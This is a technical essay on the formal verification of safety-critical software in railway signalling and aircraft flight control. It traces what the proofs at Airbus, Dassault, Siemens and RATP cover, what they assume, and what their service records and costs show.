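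Configuration data can also be wrong. Interlocking suppliers usually write one general program and adapt it to each site with tables of routes and points. If someone swaps the entries for routes A and B, a correct program will clear A with the points set for B. Ter Beek and colleagues describe tools that check such tables against formal rules. But if the installers have crossed the wires at the trackside, the table can satisfy every rule and still not match the track.

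**The specification.** Suppose the designer changes "Train enters" so that it also turns the lock off. Both signals are red at that moment, so the rule still preserves the invariant, as do the others. But "Move points" can now run while the train is passing, and the train derails. The proof cannot reveal the mistake because the invariant covers only the points ahead of a green signal and omits the requirement to hold the points still beneath a train.

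A formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification (verification), but not that the specification is the right one (validation). Brown and colleagues write that formal analysis covers each stated requirement completely but does not guarantee that every requirement has been stated.

Tools can help with part of the validation by checking that a specification gives an output for every input and does not contradict itself. Wiels, Delmas and colleagues (2012), in *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software*, also recommend checking that no constraint already follows from the others. In the junction example, that check would flag the ban on two green signals, which follows from the specification's other lines. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, warn that formal methods cannot solve the general problem of finding all the missing requirements.

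Engineers can also lose part of a requirement's meaning when they translate it into logic. A railway rule may require a clear junction, for example, which an engineer may write as "section clear". A wagon stopped just outside the section, with its end overhanging the other track, satisfies the formula but not the rule. Only someone who knows the railway is likely to notice. Brown and colleagues do find, however, that writers using formal notation have to settle points they would otherwise postpone until coding.

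Engineers usually prove properties of the source code, but the computer runs the compiler's translation of it. In "Clear A", the source turns the lock on before it turns the signal green. If the compiler reverses the two assignments, the signal is briefly green while the points can still move, even though the theorem about the source is still true. Brown and colleagues therefore require evidence that these properties also hold for the compiled code.

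A faulty proof checker might accept a false theorem, such as the invariant for the junction without its guard. Lean, a widely used checker, had several such faults in 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled code and logical definition gave different results for the same input. From that contradiction the security company could "prove" anything. This worked only in proofs that rely on the compiler, and Lean listed that reliance among the proof's assumptions. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 28 July report a more serious fault, in the small core program that checks every proof. A malicious program could make the core accept any statement. The developers have since fixed both faults.

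These cases needed deliberate trickery, so they are weak evidence that an honest proof of an interlocking would be wrong. The developers of seL4, a proved operating system kernel, write in *What the Proofs Assume* that they consider a checking error very unlikely and expect far more trouble from their assumptions about hardware and low-level code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, reports 105 million automated test runs on a file compression library proved in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the proved code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on, and a crash in a part of the library that nobody had proved.

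The proof assumes that the hardware works. Suppose the junction's program has correctly cleared B, and a cosmic ray then flips the bit that holds signal A from red to green. Both signals are now green, but the theorem doesn't cover this state because the program's rules can't produce it. Hoare hoped that proofs of the program, the compiler and the circuits would one day leave confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Confidence in the junction would also depend on whether the detector works and whether the invariant is correct.

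A proof also assumes something about the state in which the program starts. The seL4 proof assumes that the kernel is already in memory and in a consistent initial state, so it doesn't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The junction's proof assumes that the section is empty at the start. If the computer restarts while a train is standing on the points, and the program sets "section" to clear without checking the detector, it can signal a second train into the first.

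The seL4 developers see a complete list of assumptions as an advantage, because reviewers can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. The remaining work is still not easy. Lecomte and colleagues, who have applied B in industry for 25 years, stress that software cannot reach SIL 4 by itself, even if engineers develop it with B. The safety case must also cover how the hardware can fail and needs a sound specification of the whole system.

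## Formal verification of aircraft flight control

The Airbus engineers who introduced proof on the A380 do not claim to have proved the flight control systems of modern airliners correct, although many people believe this has been done. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues wrote in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009) that no cost-effective industrial technique could prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues still considered completely formal development impractical for most avionics software in *Formalise to automate* (2018).

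Airbus has proved that individual functions in its code do what their detailed specifications require. It has also proved that some whole programs have general properties, such as the absence of overflow, that do not depend on what the program is for. Neither kind of proof shows that the aircraft responds correctly to the pilot.

### Unit proofs in place of unit tests

To unit-test a function, an engineer writes a program that calls it with chosen inputs, runs both on a computer like the one in the aircraft, and compares the outputs with the expected ones. In *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*, Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues (1999) planned to replace much of this work with proofs. They chose Caveat, a tool for C programs from the French atomic energy commission (CEA). Ordinary software developers had to be able to use it, and the proofs had to replace the most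 tedious tests, because doing both the proofs and those tests would cost more. Avionics code suited the plan because its loops are simple, and most only fill or search an array.

Airbus began using Caveat in development in 2002. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proofs later replaced some of the tests of critical software on the A380, A400M and A350. These proofs apply to handwritten code. But Airbus generates most of its flight control code automatically from diagrams, according to Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues in *Model Checking Flight Control Systems*, so the unit proofs don't cover most of it.

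For a unit proof, an engineer writes the function's detailed requirements as a contract in logic and lists the data that each output may depend on. A programmer then writes the function in C. The tool works out which data the code uses, and the engineer compares this with the design. Next, the tool tries to prove the contract, and the engineer examines anything it could not prove. If the function calls others, the tool replaces them with simplified stand-ins, so each proof covers only one function.

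Brahmi and colleagues describe a real function that checks whether a device has finished copying data into memory. The function must read the device's 32-bit status register exactly once. If the "busy" bit is on, it must return "busy". If the busy bit is off, it must return "transfer error" when the "error" bit is on and "OK" when it is off. The tool proved all this automatically for each of the 4.3 billion values the register can hold. The proof does not show that the device sets its busy bit at the right moment, or that the rest of the program waits when the function returns "busy".

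A programmer who misunderstands a function may call it incorrectly, and unit proofs do not catch this error. Souyris and colleagues were therefore working on "integration proof", which verifies a group of functions together. They kept each group much smaller than a whole program so that the tool could still prove most of the obligations automatically.

By 2010 Caveat was obsolete, although it proved 96% of its obligations automatically. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017) describes its replacement by part of Frama-C, a newer set of tools from CEA. In a first trial in 2011, the new tool proved fewer than half of the obligations automatically. On a benchmark of Airbus modules, it automatically proved 35% to 100% of the obligations in each module in 2012, and 90% to 100% in 2016. With an engineer guiding the remaining proofs, the lowest figure in 2016 was 95%. Many of these modules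 appear from their names to be device drivers and hardware tests.

Airbus has since built a process that lets engineers check a function against its contract by either proof or testing. Brahmi and colleagues report that on two medium-sized projects, proof was suitable for about 90% of the code. About 90% of the proofs were automatic once engineers supplied the loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. Assembly code still needed tests.

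### Properties of whole programs

The unit proofs assume that there are no run-time errors, such as division by zero or arithmetic overflow. Astrée can check this assumption for a complete program. Monniaux and Miné explain in *Verification of Control System Software* that interest in such tools grew after an overflow led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

Souyris and Delmas tried Astrée on an unnamed Airbus control program with about 200,000 lines of C and over 10,000 global variables. Each analysis took about six hours on a PC. The first produced 467 alarms, and better settings cut these to 327. Many came from one function that interpolates between table entries and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Astrée could not rule out a difference of zero, although neighbouring entries in the table they examined always differed by more than 1. When the engineers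 told Astrée to analyse each position in the table separately, those alarms disappeared, along with many others that depended on the function's results, leaving 11.

The engineers eventually removed every false alarm. At least one alarm was genuine, because the program stored a constant too large for its 32-bit variable. The C standard leaves the result to the compiler, and most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, so the error was probably harmless.

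Monniaux and Miné report that Astrée analysed the A380's fly-by-wire code in 14 hours with no false alarms. They cite this code as an example after mentioning programs of over a million lines, but do not give its size. Astrée is this precise because it is designed for control programs, which do not use features such as recursion, and because it includes methods for analysing common components such as digital filters.

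Souyris and Delmas stress that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. A program that moved the elevators the wrong way at every command could pass the analysis.

Flight control software must also produce its outputs on time. A tool called aiT analyses the compiled program with a model of the processor and calculates an upper limit on each task's running time, which may be longer than the true maximum. Stackanalyzer calculates a similar limit on the size of each task's stack, the memory that holds the data of functions in progress. Fluctuat calculates how far rounding can move a result from the exact value.

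These analyses also support the unit proofs, because Frama-C can treat a calculation as exact if Fluctuat has shown that the rounding errors are small enough and Astrée has excluded overflow. In 2018 Airbus was claiming certification credit for its stack and timing analyses, meaning that the authorities accepted them in place of other required work. It also used Astrée before certification, and was still introducing Fluctuat to its development teams.

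### From diagrams to machine code

Airbus designs its flight control systems in SCADE, a graphical language. Engineers draw blocks joined by lines, and each line carries one value per computing cycle. A block may add two values or remember one until the next cycle. Every block has an exact mathematical meaning, so a code generator can translate the diagram into C. Because Airbus uses a qualified generator, it can do some of its checking on the diagram instead of the code. However, if the diagram contains the wrong condition for extending a spoiler, the generated code will contain it too.

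A compiler then turns the C into machine code. The developers of one compiler, CompCert, proved that any machine code it produces behaves as the source program does, so proofs about the C also hold for the machine code. A team from Airbus and French research institutes (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues) evaluated CompCert for level A flight control software. By 2018 Airbus was introducing it on operational projects.

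The CompCert compiler received certification credit only in early 2026, according to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026). AbsInt, which sells CompCert and Astrée, describes this as the first such credit for critical avionics software. The computer is for the ATR 42 and 72, regional turboprops with mechanical flight controls, so its software is not fly-by-wire software.

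### Attempts to prove more

A flight control design can be wrong even if the generator and compiler are perfect, so Airbus tried model checking on the SCADE diagrams themselves. Bochot and colleagues describe four studies.

| Software | What Airbus tried to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A340-500/600 secondary flight control computer | High-level requirements, with two early tools | Promising for true-or-false logic, poor for numbers |
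| The same computer | Twelve varied problems, with SCADE's own model checker | Eight analyses worked, four failed |
| A400M primary flight control | 135 detailed requirements on three functions | No better than tests at finding errors, and two to three times slower |
| A380 ground spoilers | One safety requirement | Found a known flaw and proved the corrected design |

In three of the four failures, the tool could not handle non-linear arithmetic, which includes multiplying one variable by another. The fourth involved several processors whose clocks are not synchronised and whose messages take time to arrive, so a realistic model has a huge number of states. The tool succeeded on three other multiprocessor problems, but only with a simplified model of the clocks and message delays.

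The A400M study had a different weakness. Its detailed requirements were so close to the diagrams that checking one against the other revealed little.

Ground spoilers are panels on the wing that reduce lift after landing so that the wheels brake better. They must not extend in flight. In one version of the A380 design, a latch did not reset properly after an unusual flight path combined with certain pilot actions. Early simulations missed the flaw and laboratory tests later exposed it, but finding it at the design stage would have been cheaper. Model checking found the same flaw, along with a second scenario in which it could appear.

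The corrected design was harder to verify. The first attempts did not finish, so the engineers proved some intermediate statements separately and used them in the main proof. That took about 48 hours on a PC with 256 MB of memory. Modern computers have far more memory, but the number of states still grows rapidly with the size of the design.

The proof covers a single processor with no resets or sensor faults, and assumes that all the wheels are either stationary or turning at the same speed. It therefore does not show that the spoilers stay retracted if a faulty sensor reports that the aircraft is on the ground. Defining "flying" was difficult. The program already calculates whether the aircraft is on the ground, but using that result in the requirement would have made the proof trivial, because the program would have been checked against its own calculation. The engineers therefore had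 to write an independent definition. They concluded that model checking was worthwhile for a few critical functions but not yet for wider use.

The French manufacturer Dassault tried to prove properties of a much larger piece of hand-written code. *Formal Verification of Hand-Coded Software* (Ledinot and Pariente, 2006) describes the work on a module of over 70,000 lines that compares readings from a group of sensors and isolates faulty ones. The module delivers about 70 values, and the team wanted to prove five safety properties for each, or 350 in all. With Caveat, one engineer needed nearly six months to prove four properties on a sample of 3,000 lines. Caveat could not handle the rest of the code because it made heavy use of aliases (different names for the same place in memory).

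The team then tried another tool, Caduceus. It succeeded on the lower levels of the program, where functions call few others. It had to show at higher levels that each of more than 100 similar data fields occupied its own place in memory. This required a separate proof for each pair, 4,950 in all, and the formulas were too large for the provers. After a year and a half, Dassault had not proved the first five properties for the whole module. Provers have improved since, as the Airbus benchmark shows, but that benchmark measures proofs of single functions.

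Dassault did better with a simpler goal. For the flight control software of its Falcon business jets, it used Frama-C experimentally to check a few hundred assertions, most of which require a value to stay within a range. According to Moy and Ledinot, interval analysis proved about 85% of them, and deductive proof dealt with the rest. The programs averaged about 50,000 lines.

### The C-130J and its anomaly rates

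The mission computers of the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, and their backups run software written in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language that tools can analyse completely. These programs total about 200,000 lines and coordinate the aircraft's systems and cockpit displays. Lockheed did not originally prove the software, according to *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the language's tools. Lockheed instead used a simpler analysis of how data moves through the program. BAE Systems later proved critical properties during maintenance, as Moy (2017) reports in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*.

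After the aircraft was certified, a British contractor analysed all its software and found significant safety-critical errors in code that had passed at level A. According to Praxis Critical Systems, the rate of remaining errors in SPARK code is a tenth of the rate in ordinary Ada, which is itself a tenth of the rate in C.

Andy German's *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003) gives rates from a range of military aircraft software. PL/M and Lucol in his table are specialised languages for embedded computers.

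| Language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines, worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (generated automatically) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PL/M | – | 20 | – |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (generated automatically) |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

On these averages, SPARK has about a sixth as many anomalies as Ada, and Ada has anywhere from a seventh as many as C to about the same number. These differences are smaller than those in the brochure. They may reflect the teams and the kinds of program as well as the languages, because nobody assigned the languages at random. The best automatically generated Ada came close to the SPARK average.

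About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. German found no discernible difference between level A and level B code, although level A requires more thorough testing. This suggests that the extra tests remove few of the anomalies that static analysis finds. The table counts anomalies in the code but does not give a failure rate.

German also gives a reason full proof was rare. Proving code against a mathematical specification proceeded at about five lines per person per day. At that rate, 200,000 lines would take 40,000 person-days, or around 180 person-years. Praxis Critical Systems, however, reports that proof on the C-130J was cheaper than the other forms of static analysis.

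### How a proof can replace a test

The A380 proofs were done under DO-178B, so Airbus had to get the certification authorities to agree that unit proof was an acceptable alternative to unit testing. DO-178C and DO-333 followed in 2011 and explicitly allow a proof to replace certain tests.

Tests have to cover every requirement, and engineers must also measure how much of the code they exercised. Code that no test reaches may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. A proof does not run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other checks, which Moy and Ledinot describe:

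- Engineers must prove each requirement completely and justify every assumption, such as the range of a sensor.
- They must show that the requirements are complete, with an output specified for every input condition.
- They must show that no output depends on data that the design did not intend it to use.
- They must look for code that serves no requirement. DO-333 requires a review or a non-formal analysis here.

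A verified compiler is one way to show that proved properties survive compilation. For SPARK, Moy suggests running the integration tests with the contracts switched on as checks. If the compiler had broken a proved property, a contract would very probably fail. Repeating the tests with the contracts switched off then shows whether the checks changed the outputs.

Some tests must still run on the aircraft's own computer, because DO-178 requires engineers to check that the software and hardware work together. Airbus also relies on tests for its high-level requirements, which it writes in ordinary language, and for timing across the integrated program. Souyris and colleagues add that a new aircraft often has new flight control computers, and that large test campaigns also reveal faults in this hardware. Replacing too many of these tests with proofs would let some hardware faults go unnoticed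 for longer.

Proof tools can be faulty too, so engineers need evidence that they work. AdaCore, which sells SPARK, explains that engineers must check a tool's output unless the tool has been qualified for that project. DO-178B distinguishes tools that can only miss an error, such as Caveat, from those that can introduce one, such as a code generator. Engineers qualified Caveat, aiT and Stackanalyzer by running them on representative cases and comparing the results with the expected ones, so confidence in the proofs depends partly on testing.

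### Costs and present use

The companies use formal verification mainly to save money. Verification accounts for about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software at Airbus, according to Brahmi and colleagues. Randimbivololona and colleagues expected proofs to take less time than unit tests, avoid the need for special test hardware and find errors earlier.

The savings come largely from later releases, because the tool can rerun old proofs with little human work when programmers change the code. On the Falcon software, setting up the automatic analysis takes about one person-month, as much as a single manual check. The analysis therefore saves nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues were confident of reaching 50% on their first two projects, but had no definite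 measurements yet.

Adoption of DO-333 was slow. In 2017 Moy wrote that no avionics certification project had acknowledged using it, and blamed this on a lack of agreement about how to apply it. In 2018 Airbus was already using its new process on the two medium-sized projects and planned to extend it to all new avionics projects. The ATR computer and the flight warning computer of Airbus's single-aisle aircraft were next. The qualification of CompCert for the ATR computer shows that at least one project had acknowledged using DO-333 by 2026.

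It is still unclear how much of the flight control code on today's Airbus aircraft has a functional proof. The figure of 90% comes from two projects that Brahmi and colleagues do not name, and the A380 accounts are no more specific than "parts" of the critical software.

There is even less public evidence about Boeing. Rapita Systems, a British verification company, lists work on the Boeing 777X flight control system, which Collins Aerospace developed. Rapita's engineers helped measure how much of the level A code the tests had exercised. The 777X work therefore included testing, but this doesn't show whether Boeing or Collins also used proofs.

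## Formal verification of railway signalling

Railway signalling has come closer than aviation to proving whole programs. Siemens develops all the safety-critical software for its automatic metros from a formal specification and proves every resulting proof obligation, as the Siemens engineer Dollé (2007) explained in the magazine *Le Rail*. The proofs do not cover the track data or the input and output routines.

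### SACEM

Formal verification of railway signalling began with SACEM, an automatic train protection system for line A of the RER, the suburban railway that crosses Paris. SACEM entered service in 1988, and by May 1989 it had cut the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two. This raised capacity by a quarter and saved the cost of building another line. According to *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994), SACEM was the first French signalling system in which software played a major part in safety. Dehbonei and Mejia both worked for GEC Alsthom, the lead contractor.

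The engineers wrote the code first, then gave its procedures preconditions and postconditions in Hoare's style and proved that the code met them. The certification authorities afterwards wanted evidence that the postconditions were right. A team therefore wrote a formal specification in B and worked down from it, while others worked up from the code until the two met. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reports that this exposed 15 to 20 differences. Dollé mentions about twenty design errors, probably the same ones.

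GEC Alsthom told Craigen and colleagues that some of the bugs found by proof, which testing had missed, were critical to safety. According to *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), trials on the track gave the first warning, revealing unsafe behaviour after the planned validation had ended, and proof then enabled engineers to fix faults that the test campaigns had missed. Bonvoisin headed the safety and reliability division for rail systems at RATP, the Paris transport operator.

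Craigen and colleagues put the formal part of the work at 120,000 hours for 9,000 lines of verified code, or about 13 hours a line. Some of that time went into inventing the method. GEC Alsthom saved nothing on testing.

### Line 14

For its next project, RATP wanted proof to begin before the code was written. In 1993 it funded Atelier B, a set of industrial tools for the B method. It then required Matra Transport, later part of Siemens, to use B for the train protection software of Métro Line 14, also called Météor. The line opened in 1998 with driverless trains. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the functions written in B were locating trains, supervising their speed, deciding how far each could go, braking automatically, and exchanging information with the interlocking and the platform doors.

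Dollé illustrates the method with the small requirement that a train in a forbidden zone must apply its emergency brake. In the abstract model, the train and the zone are sets of positions, and the brake is on exactly when the sets overlap. Refinement replaces the sets with numbers that a program can compare. The train extends from a to b and the zone from c to d, and the code works through the possible cases. For example, it leaves the brake off if b ≤ c.

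Dollé leaves the proof of this case as an exercise for the reader, but the proof is impossible. Suppose the train extends from 100 to 150 and the zone from 150 to 300. They share position 150, so the brake should be on, yet the code leaves it off. The condition should be b < c. Dollé may have planted the mistake deliberately. Tests with the end of the train at 149 and 151 would both pass, so a tester can easily miss this kind of fault, but a prover exposes it.

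Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, report that the real model had 1,150 components and about 115,000 lines of B, which produced 27,800 proof obligations. Matra proved all of them, though about 8.1%, or some 2,250, needed manual proof. The paper's figure of 150,000 lines for the generated Ada program includes data about the track and trains as well as the code translated from B, so the code alone must be shorter.

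Matra did no unit tests on the safety-critical software. Dehbonei and Mejia argue that this was justified because the proof obligations cover every path through a procedure and every value of its variables. Functional tests are still necessary because they compare the software with what the customer wanted. Siemens derives these tests only from the plain-language specification, because tests derived from the formal one would repeat any mistake an engineer made in translating a requirement into B.

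RATP also ran its own validation in parallel with the supplier's. Its engineers built 23 models and ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulator. They made 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, counted over three versions of three applications. Boulanger and Gallardo report that the supplier corrected every safety-critical anomaly before releasing the final version, but they do not say how many of the 110 were in proved code.

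### The Vital Coded Processor

SACEM's developers designed the Vital Coded Processor to catch compiler errors and flipped bits, which a proof of the source code does not cover. It checks the calculations while the program runs. Siemens later used it with B on Line 14 and on its other automatic metros.

Each variable X has two parts, its ordinary value X_F and a check value X_C. Dollé gives the formula:

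X_C = -(2^k · X_F mod A) + B_X + D

A and 2^k are large fixed numbers. B_X is a signature that depends on the variable and the calculations that produced it. D changes in every computing cycle, so a value left over from an earlier cycle fails the check.

For example, let A be 97 and 2^k be 128, and ignore D. X is 5 with signature 20, so its check value is -58 + 20 = -38. Y is 7 with signature 33, so its check value is -23 + 33 = 10. When the program adds X and Y, it also adds their check values. A separate tool has already calculated from the source code that the signature of the sum should be 20 + 33 = 53. To recover the actual signature, we add 128 times the ordinary result to the check value and take the remainder after division by 97.

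| What the computer does | Ordinary result | Check value | Signature (should be 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds X and Y correctly | 12 | -28 | 53 |
| Adds correctly, then one bit of the result flips | 13 | -28 | 84 |
| Adds X to itself by mistake | 10 | -76 | 40 |

With numbers this small, about one random error in 97 would go unnoticed. Siemens uses numbers of around 10^14, which reduces the chance to about one in 10^14. Even a computer that made a thousand errors an hour would let one through about once in 10^11 hours. A special circuit compares the signatures at the end of each cycle. If they differ, it switches every output to its restrictive state, which stops trains.

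This allows Siemens to use an ordinary Pentium processor and an uncertified compiler, provided that the compiler and the tool that predicts the signatures do not share a fault. Dollé argues that they do not, because different developers built them. The experiment with 27 versions showed that separately developed programs can still share faults, but the assumption is safer here because the two tools do different jobs, so a mistake in one is unlikely to produce a matching mistake in the other.

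According to Dollé, this keeps dangerous failures below 10^-9 per hour across the whole train control system of a New York subway line. The figure can cover only errors in executing the program, because the processor does not protect against design errors or wrong sensor readings.

### Roissy and New York

The models grew larger after Line 14. Siemens used B for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, which opened in 2007, and for New York's L train (the Canarsie line). Siemens dates the New York deployment to 2006, while MTA's *CBTC* (2025), a page from the city's transit operator, gives 2009.

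The New York system is a form of communications-based train control (CBTC). Each train calculates its own position and reports it by radio. A trackside computer sends back the point it must not pass, just behind the train ahead, and the train calculates a speed that lets it stop before that point. The line also carries trains without this equipment, which makes the software more complicated.

| System | Lines of B | Proof obligations | Share needing manual proof |
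|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Line 14 | 115,000 | 27,800 | 8.1% |
| Roissy shuttle | 183,000 | 43,610 | 3.3% |
| New York, Canarsie line | Nearly 270,000 | Over 80,000 | 10 to 20% is usual with Atelier B |

Such counts are only a rough guide. CLEARSY, the company that sells Atelier B, gives about 322,000 lines of B and 75,000 proofs for two computers on the Roissy shuttle in *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms*. Its line count includes comments, but these cannot explain the extra proofs, so the page probably covers more of the software or a later version.

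More than half of the work at Roissy went into the abstract model, according to *Using B as a High Level Programming Language*, a set of slides about the project. About a third of that work was reading documents and asking questions about them. The engineers also had to check 290 extra rules that the prover relied on, because a false rule could have let it accept a false proof obligation. Another prover confirmed 243 of the rules, and engineers checked the remaining 47 partly or wholly by hand.

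Automation has reduced the manual work of refinement. On Line 14 engineers refined the model by hand, whereas on the Canarsie line a tool derived 75% of the concrete model from the abstract one. Essamé and Dollé (2006), in *B in Large-Scale Projects*, claim that B is cheaper than conventional development over the whole project. They are describing their own employer's method, and an outsider would need the project accounts to check the claim.

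### The service record

The operator and the supplier report an almost perfect record in service. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour in SACEM in 26 years, and that the Line 14 software had never needed modification since the line opened. Dollé wrote in 2007 that no anomaly had been found since that opening in any software Siemens had developed in this way. CLEARSY also has an interest, and one of its engineers co-wrote the history by ter Beek and colleagues, which describes Atelier B as a tool for "defect-free proven software".

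Bonvoisin's claim about Line 14 is the most convincing of these, because changes to safety software leave records and the operator would know about them. But RATP had promoted B for over twenty years and paid for its tools, so it is not a neutral source. Dollé's claim is broader and harder to check, since it depends on how hard anyone looked.

RATP found the 110 anomalies before the final release, so they do not contradict either claim. But they make it hard to credit proof alone for the good record, because RATP's tests and review of the specifications also removed faults.

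The record also cannot establish a very low failure rate. Eighteen years is about 158,000 hours, which supports a rate below about 2 × 10^-5 per hour for the line as a whole, with 95% confidence, under the formula for failure-free testing. Counting each train's computer separately would improve the figure, but not by the factor of almost 20,000 needed to reach 10^-9 per hour.

### From the software to the whole system

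By 2016 Bonvoisin thought that safety-critical software was almost mastered, but that the systems around it were far from mastered. Each program in a train control system relies on assumptions about the other programs, the equipment and the staff. Suppose a train reports its position and then rolls back ten metres. The trackside computer uses the report to set a limit for the following train, which stops at that limit. Both programs meet their specifications, but the trains collide unless someone has required a margin for rolling back.

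Engineers use Event-B to look for such gaps. CLEARSY applied it to the new train control system on New York's Flushing line. The models covered train movements, points and speed limits, and the engineers proved that trains could not collide, exceed their speed limits or run over unlocked points. To complete the proofs, they had to state what each subsystem assumed about the others, and they passed these assumptions on to the parties involved. They later reused much of the model on a second New York project with a different interlocking.

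RATP had a further reason to try this on Octys, its own CBTC system, which lets the operator replace one supplier's equipment with another's. No single supplier is responsible for the complete safety argument, and suppliers may not want to share the details of their products. For each safety property, CLEARSY's engineers first wrote an informal argument and then formalised it. The process often revealed gaps or unstated assumptions. The proofs also showed which assumptions were needed, so RATP could concentrate on checking those.

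Alstom had a similar problem with the trackside computer of its Urbalis 400 metro system. Its engineers had proved in B that the software matched its specification, but that proof did not show that the specified algorithm kept trains apart. They then worked with CLEARSY and the University of Düsseldorf on an Event-B model that linked the real positions of trains to the zones the software calculates around them.

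### Checking interlockings automatically

B can also produce interlocking software. Dehbonei and Mejia describe an early example of about 3,000 lines of Ada. But model checking is more common for interlockings, because it needs little manual proof and the same kind of program has to be checked again for each station.

Early studies in the 1990s covered only small networks or parts of them. Researchers later systematically tested the limits of two widely used model checkers, NuSMV and SPIN. Neither could handle more than a small network, because larger ones had too many states.

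Most railway safety properties are local, which helps verification. Whether two trains can meet at a junction usually depends on only a few nearby signals and track sections, so a tool can leave out the rest of the station. Commercial tools from Prover Technology and Systerel combine modern solvers with k-induction, described earlier.

These tools have also reduced the work of writing models. Signalling engineers enter the track layout and route table in a notation they already know, and the tool generates the model and the properties to check. Because the tool checks the interlocking for a particular station, it can find mistakes in that station's data as well as in the general program.

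RATP first tried Prover's tool in 2009 on Line 3bis, alongside conventional testing, and then used it for the interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Alstom has used Systerel's tool, S3, on metro lines in cities including Amsterdam and Guadalajara. In 2026 S3 was in use on ARGOS, a programme of new interlockings from Hitachi and Thales for the French national railway. RATP has also used S3 since 2024 on a family of interlockings built from relays instead of software.

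### Checking the track data

Line 14's software keeps the general program separate from the data that describe the track and trains. The proof of the program assumes that the data satisfy certain conditions, for example about how track sections connect.

RATP checked the Line 14 data with a tool that reconstructed the track description from the data in the computers and compared it with the original. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this comparison found a great many errors. A second check, against safety rules written in a formal language, found further problems, as well as some track layouts that nobody had planned for but that turned out to be acceptable.

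These tools were specific to one project and hard to maintain. In 2009 RATP redesigned a newer tool, OVADO, to work on any line. Engineers write the rules in B, and the tool evaluates them on the line's data, so a new requirement means a new rule instead of a new program. Siemens built a similar tool on ProB, a model checker for B. In the tool's first trial, Siemens gave it data containing three deliberate errors. It found all three and a real mistake that manual review had missed.

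Some suppliers run two independent tools on the same data in case one misses an error. Ter Beek and colleagues describe this kind of data checking as standard practice on railway projects worldwide.

### What the standards require

EN 50128 did not require formal methods, even at the highest integrity levels. Like its successor, EN 50716, it left developers a choice, and Bonvoisin confirms that they could rely entirely on tests. Ter Beek and colleagues wrongly call formal methods "mandatory" at those levels, though elsewhere they write that the standard strongly recommends them. The 2011 edition of EN 50128 named model checking explicitly. EN 50716 extends the rules to software on trains and puts more emphasis on modelling.

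The difference affected procurement in Paris. In the early 2000s only Alstom and Siemens used B, and European procurement law prevented RATP from demanding it, so RATP asked in its tenders for B or a method of equivalent proving power. Some suppliers offered graphical languages such as SCADE, without proof.

In 2010 RATP began proving properties of its suppliers' finished software itself, using a method called PERF. A tool translates the supplier's code into a formal model and adds assumptions about the software's surroundings. A proof engine then either proves each safety requirement or returns a counterexample. Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF up to 2016 revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, in time to fix them before the system opened. He does not say how many bugs it found, and RATP developed the method. Still, this is better evidence that proof is useful than a clean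 service record would be, because the software had already passed its other checks. RATP also found that replacing validation tests with proof reduced the total validation work by roughly a quarter.

### AI in the verification process

Prover Technology is working on AI that guides a model checker's search for a proof. Ter Beek and colleagues also expect language models to help translate written railway rules into logic, suggest invariants and explain counterexamples.

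These uses carry different risks. If a language model suggests a false invariant, the proof fails and the engineer loses only some time. If it mistranslates a rule about locking points, the checker may correctly prove the wrong property. Ter Beek and colleagues warn that the model's output can look convincing when it is wrong, and that people tend to trust it too readily. They want railway engineers and formal methods specialists to check the output independently.

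## How sensors fail and how software fails

The proofs at Airbus and on the Paris metro assume that the program receives correct readings and runs on a working computer. Sensors and computers break, so designers install several of each and let the working ones outvote the broken one. This works when they break at different times, but not when every computer runs the same faulty program, because they all produce the same wrong answer.

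### Stuck, drifting, spiking, blocked and lost

An airliner's computers calculate its airspeed from two pressures. A forward-pointing tube called a pitot probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and small holes in the side of the fuselage measure the pressure of the surrounding air. A vane turns with the airflow to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

Ice can cause different errors in the same pitot probe, depending on which openings it blocks. If it blocks the front of the tube but not the drain hole, the pressure inside falls to that of the surrounding air, and the indicated speed drops towards zero. If it blocks both, the tube traps air at a fixed pressure. The indicated speed then barely changes in level flight, even if the actual speed does, and rises in a climb because the outside pressure falls.

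A track circuit detects trains by passing current along one rail, through a relay at the far end of the section and back along the other rail. While the current holds the relay closed, the section counts as clear. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay opens and the section counts as occupied. A power cut or a broken wire also opens the relay, which only stops trains. Rust or crushed leaves that insulate the wheels from the rails, or stray current that feeds the relay, are more dangerous because they can make an occupied section appear clear.

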